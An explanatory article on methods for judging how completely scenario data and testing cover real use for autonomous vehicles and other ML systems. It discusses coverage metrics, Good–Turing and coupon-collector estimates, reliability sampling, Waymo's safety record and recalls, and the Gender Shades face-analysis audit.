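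The closest evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company prepared for driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo began with test scenarios from the Phoenix suburbs and added ones for denser streets, such as a pedestrian jumping out of the back of a delivery truck. The evaluation used over 13,000 scenarios.

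Waymo checked its scenario database against 419 simulated collisions that followed a test driver taking over from the software on the road. In each case, another road user had started the conflict. The database did not cover 106 of the collisions (25%), and 46 of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

A systematic search for scenarios therefore missed a good deal. But the 25% figure can't show whether gaps predict failures, because Waymo doesn't report how many of the conflicts its software handled well were also missing. If a quarter of those were missing too, coverage would be unrelated to collisions. The check also concerns test scenarios, so it provides no evidence about training data.

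### Categories and tags in recorded traffic

To estimate completeness, driving researchers usually sort recorded traffic into scenario categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in ahead". De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, did this with drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the one under test and found over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. They also gave each scenario tags, for example for a truck nearby or a vehicle in the left lane. Their main score is

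tag coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)

where *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, and the sum runs over all pairs of tag and category. This resembles 2-way combinatorial coverage, except that each pair needs *n* examples to count in full.

The 18 tags and ten categories formed 180 pairs, and each pair occurred at least ten times, so coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. For *n* = 100, coverage calculated from the pair counts is 96.6%. But none of the tags describes weather or light, so a dataset with no night recordings could get the same scores.

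De Gelder and colleagues also measured how much of the recorded driving the categories capture. About 75% of all moments fell into at least one scenario. In the other 25%, no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list, or there was no other vehicle at all. They point out that adding one category, "no leading vehicle", would raise this score to 100%, which would require no new recordings. They leave the question of what scores are high enough to future work.

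A *saturation curve* shows how coverage grows as a team adds recordings. If the curve flattens, new recordings are mostly repeating what the team already has, and the level where it flattens is an estimate of the total. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) fits such a curve to inD, a public traffic dataset, and estimates that the dataset is 81.52% complete for the chosen scenario parameters. The method is less certain than the two decimal places suggest. The fitted curve overestimates completeness when single scenarios cover a large part of the space. With a larger internal dataset of about 1.6 million trajectories, rare recording errors kept adding cases that looked new, and the fit did not settle.

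### The chance that the next scenario is new

Suppose a team records 10,000 scenarios and 40 of them are the only ones of their type. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next scenario will be of a new type is

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of scenarios) = 40/10,000 = 0.4%

This is because each of the 40 would be of a new type to a team that had collected only the other 9,999 scenarios, while each of the remaining 9,960 would belong to a known type. A fleet that met 1,000 scenarios a day would at first meet about four a day of types missing from the collection. It might handle all four well, since a new type is not necessarily difficult.

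The estimate needs no assumptions about how common the different types are, as *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) explains, though it varies a lot in small samples. But it does need independent samples. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that if each sample depends strongly on the one before, the estimate can stay wrong however much data one collects. Recordings from a continuous drive probably have this problem. A car that drives through fog only once may record 20 foggy scenarios in a row, so fog would not count as a type seen once, and the team would underestimate how much it has yet to see.

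The answer also depends on how finely the team divides situations into types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from unseen situations to rare ones. It measures the share of real use that falls into situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. With a minimum of five examples, the paper reports a share of about 95% both for movement data from wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

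These figures are less alarming than they look. One of the wearable datasets had 1,533 short recordings. Pal and colleagues sorted them into 14 situations by activity alone and into 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and the 95% comes from a still finer division. They also calculated their results from observed frequencies, which give every unseen situation a probability of zero, so the results leave out the probability of unseen situations that Good–Turing was designed to estimate. A model can also do well on rare situations. If it is right 99% of the time on the well-covered 5% of use and 90% of the time overall, it must be right about 89.5% of the time on the other 95%.

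### When to stop looking for new types

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask how many scenarios a team has to record before it can stop. They treat this as a *coupon collector's problem*, like working out how many packets of football cards someone must buy to complete the set. The method has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each type occurs.
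2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a chosen frequency, and scale down the others to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95% or 99% of the simulations.

If the team has recorded more scenarios than this without meeting a new type, it concludes that its list includes every type at least as common as the imaginary one. These are the results for an invented distribution of 15 motorway types:

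| Frequency of the unseen type | Scenarios needed for 95% | Scenarios needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,991 | 4,608 |
| 0.01% | 29,966 | 45,930 |
| 0.001% | 332,544 | 510,755 |

Because the imaginary type is much rarer than the known ones, the values in the 95% column should be close to 3/*p*, as for finding one rare kind of picture. The last value would then be about 300,000, the figure Hauer and colleagues report for two other distributions.

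In one worked example, a team has recorded 50,000 scenarios of 45 types. To be 99% certain of finding a type with a frequency of 0.01%, it needs 46,561 scenarios, so it can stop recording. To be as certain of finding a type with a frequency of 0.001%, it would need over ten times as many and would have to continue.

But the calculation allows for only one unseen type. If real traffic contains 100 rare types, each with a frequency of 0.01%, a sample of 50,000 has a 99.3% chance of including any given type but about a 49% chance of missing at least one. Good–Turing suits this case better because it estimates the combined frequency of all unseen types.

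Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types hardly matters. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tried the method on the same motorway recordings that de Gelder and colleagues used, and got a different result. A neural network sorted the scenarios into categories, and the researchers varied how many it could use. These are the numbers of scenarios needed for 95% certainty:

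| Categories | Unseen type at 0.1% | Unseen type at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Dividing traffic more finely creates very rare categories, which take longer to find than an unseen type with a frequency of 0.1%. When the unseen type is rarer than nearly all the others, the number of categories makes no clear difference, as Hauer and colleagues found.

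The middle column is a problem for a safety case, though. Roßberg and colleagues trained their network on 9,841 scenarios. By this method, the collection is complete when divided into 64 categories but far from complete when divided into 253, and they know of no reliable way to choose between the two. They also balanced the data to include roughly equal numbers of scenarios in which the vehicle stayed in lane, moved left and moved right, so the frequencies in their calculation are not those of real traffic.

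Hauer and colleagues warn that recording more data in the wrong place will not help, since driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. Their calculation assumes that every scenario is an independent draw from all the traffic the system will meet. If a team can't justify that assumption, the certainty of 95% or 99% applies only to the roads it recorded.

### Estimating reliability by sampling real use

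A team can also estimate reliability without listing any types, by testing the system on a random sample of real use. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of the system completing 3,000 independent, representative trials without a failure would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A team that observes this result can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If one trial had failed, the team would need about 4,740 trials in total to make the same claim.

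The calculation for failure-free trials is nearly identical to the one behind Hauer and colleagues' 2,991 scenarios, but the conclusion is much more useful. Their method puts an upper bound on how common an unseen scenario type can be, and a car might still fail in types that the team has recorded hundreds of times. Failure-free trials put an upper bound on the failure rate itself, including failures from causes that nobody thought to list.

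The drawback is the amount of testing required for rare and serious failures. Hauer and colleagues cite a calculation, based on fatal accidents on German motorways, that requires 6.61 billion kilometres of test driving. Simulation reduces the cost but may not make enough testing feasible. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts the required test distance into a number of scenarios and estimates that this is about ten times as many as developers can feasibly simulate. Strictly speaking, a team also has to start counting again whenever it changes the software, unless it can argue that the change does not affect safety.

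Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine sampling with robustness tests to get more information from each test. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate how robustly the network gives the right answer within each one. They then weight the cells by the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. In simplified form:

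probability of error per input = Σ (share of use in the cell) × (error rate in the cell)

The four pedestrian situations from the earlier example can stand in for cells, with invented error rates:

| Situation | Share of use | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, daylight | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Child, daylight | 20% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| Adult, dusk | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Child, dusk | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |

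The overall error rate is 0.45%, and children at dusk account for 44% of it although they make up 2% of use. A coverage score would record only that the tests included all four situations. The calculation also indicates where better data would help most, but it requires the team to know the operational profile, which the MLEAP researchers found hard to obtain. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated their tool only on simplified cases. Images from a car's camera would need far more cells, and the method assumes that a few tests can characterise each cell.

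### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo has now driven enough miles to measure safety directly. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). These results are much stronger evidence of safety than any coverage score, although the analysis is Waymo's own. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles.

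Even so, on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept running on city streets.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in July, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority relative to other hazards.

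The cause field in the filing is blank, and the filing doesn't mention training data. It describes cars that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. More varied images of cones and signs might have helped if a car failed to recognise the zone, but they might have made no difference if it recognised the zone but gave priority to avoiding another hazard. Neither the filing nor Sataua's report contains evidence that a gap in the training data was to blame.

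Freeway construction zones were a known scenario type by November, because Waymo had recorded at least 13 events, changed its software in response and reported them to the regulator. A completeness score based on scenario types would have counted the type as covered, but cars still drove into a closure. The methods for recorded traffic address only how to find missing scenario types, not how to handle them reliably.

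The crash statistics are also too broad to reveal this kind of weakness, because they average over all the miles driven and don't count a car entering a closed lane if it hits nothing. Other recalls have also concerned narrow situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that moved off before a stopped school bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. Such filings list only the situations that went wrong, so they can't show how often Waymo's cars fail across rare situations.

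### An audit of face analysis

Averages can also hide high error rates for particular groups of people. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of a test set, a system that misclassified 34.7% of them and 0.8% of everyone else would still be 97.5% accurate overall.

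The errors matched a gap in the data that researchers commonly used. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one public collection of faces and 86.2% of another. But these were benchmark collections, and the companies had not published their training data, so the audit couldn't establish that under-representation caused the errors. The chest X-ray experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues is better evidence of cause because it deliberately changed the balance of men and women, though it studied a different task. An auditor would need both a company's training data and its product to connect the two kinds of evidence.
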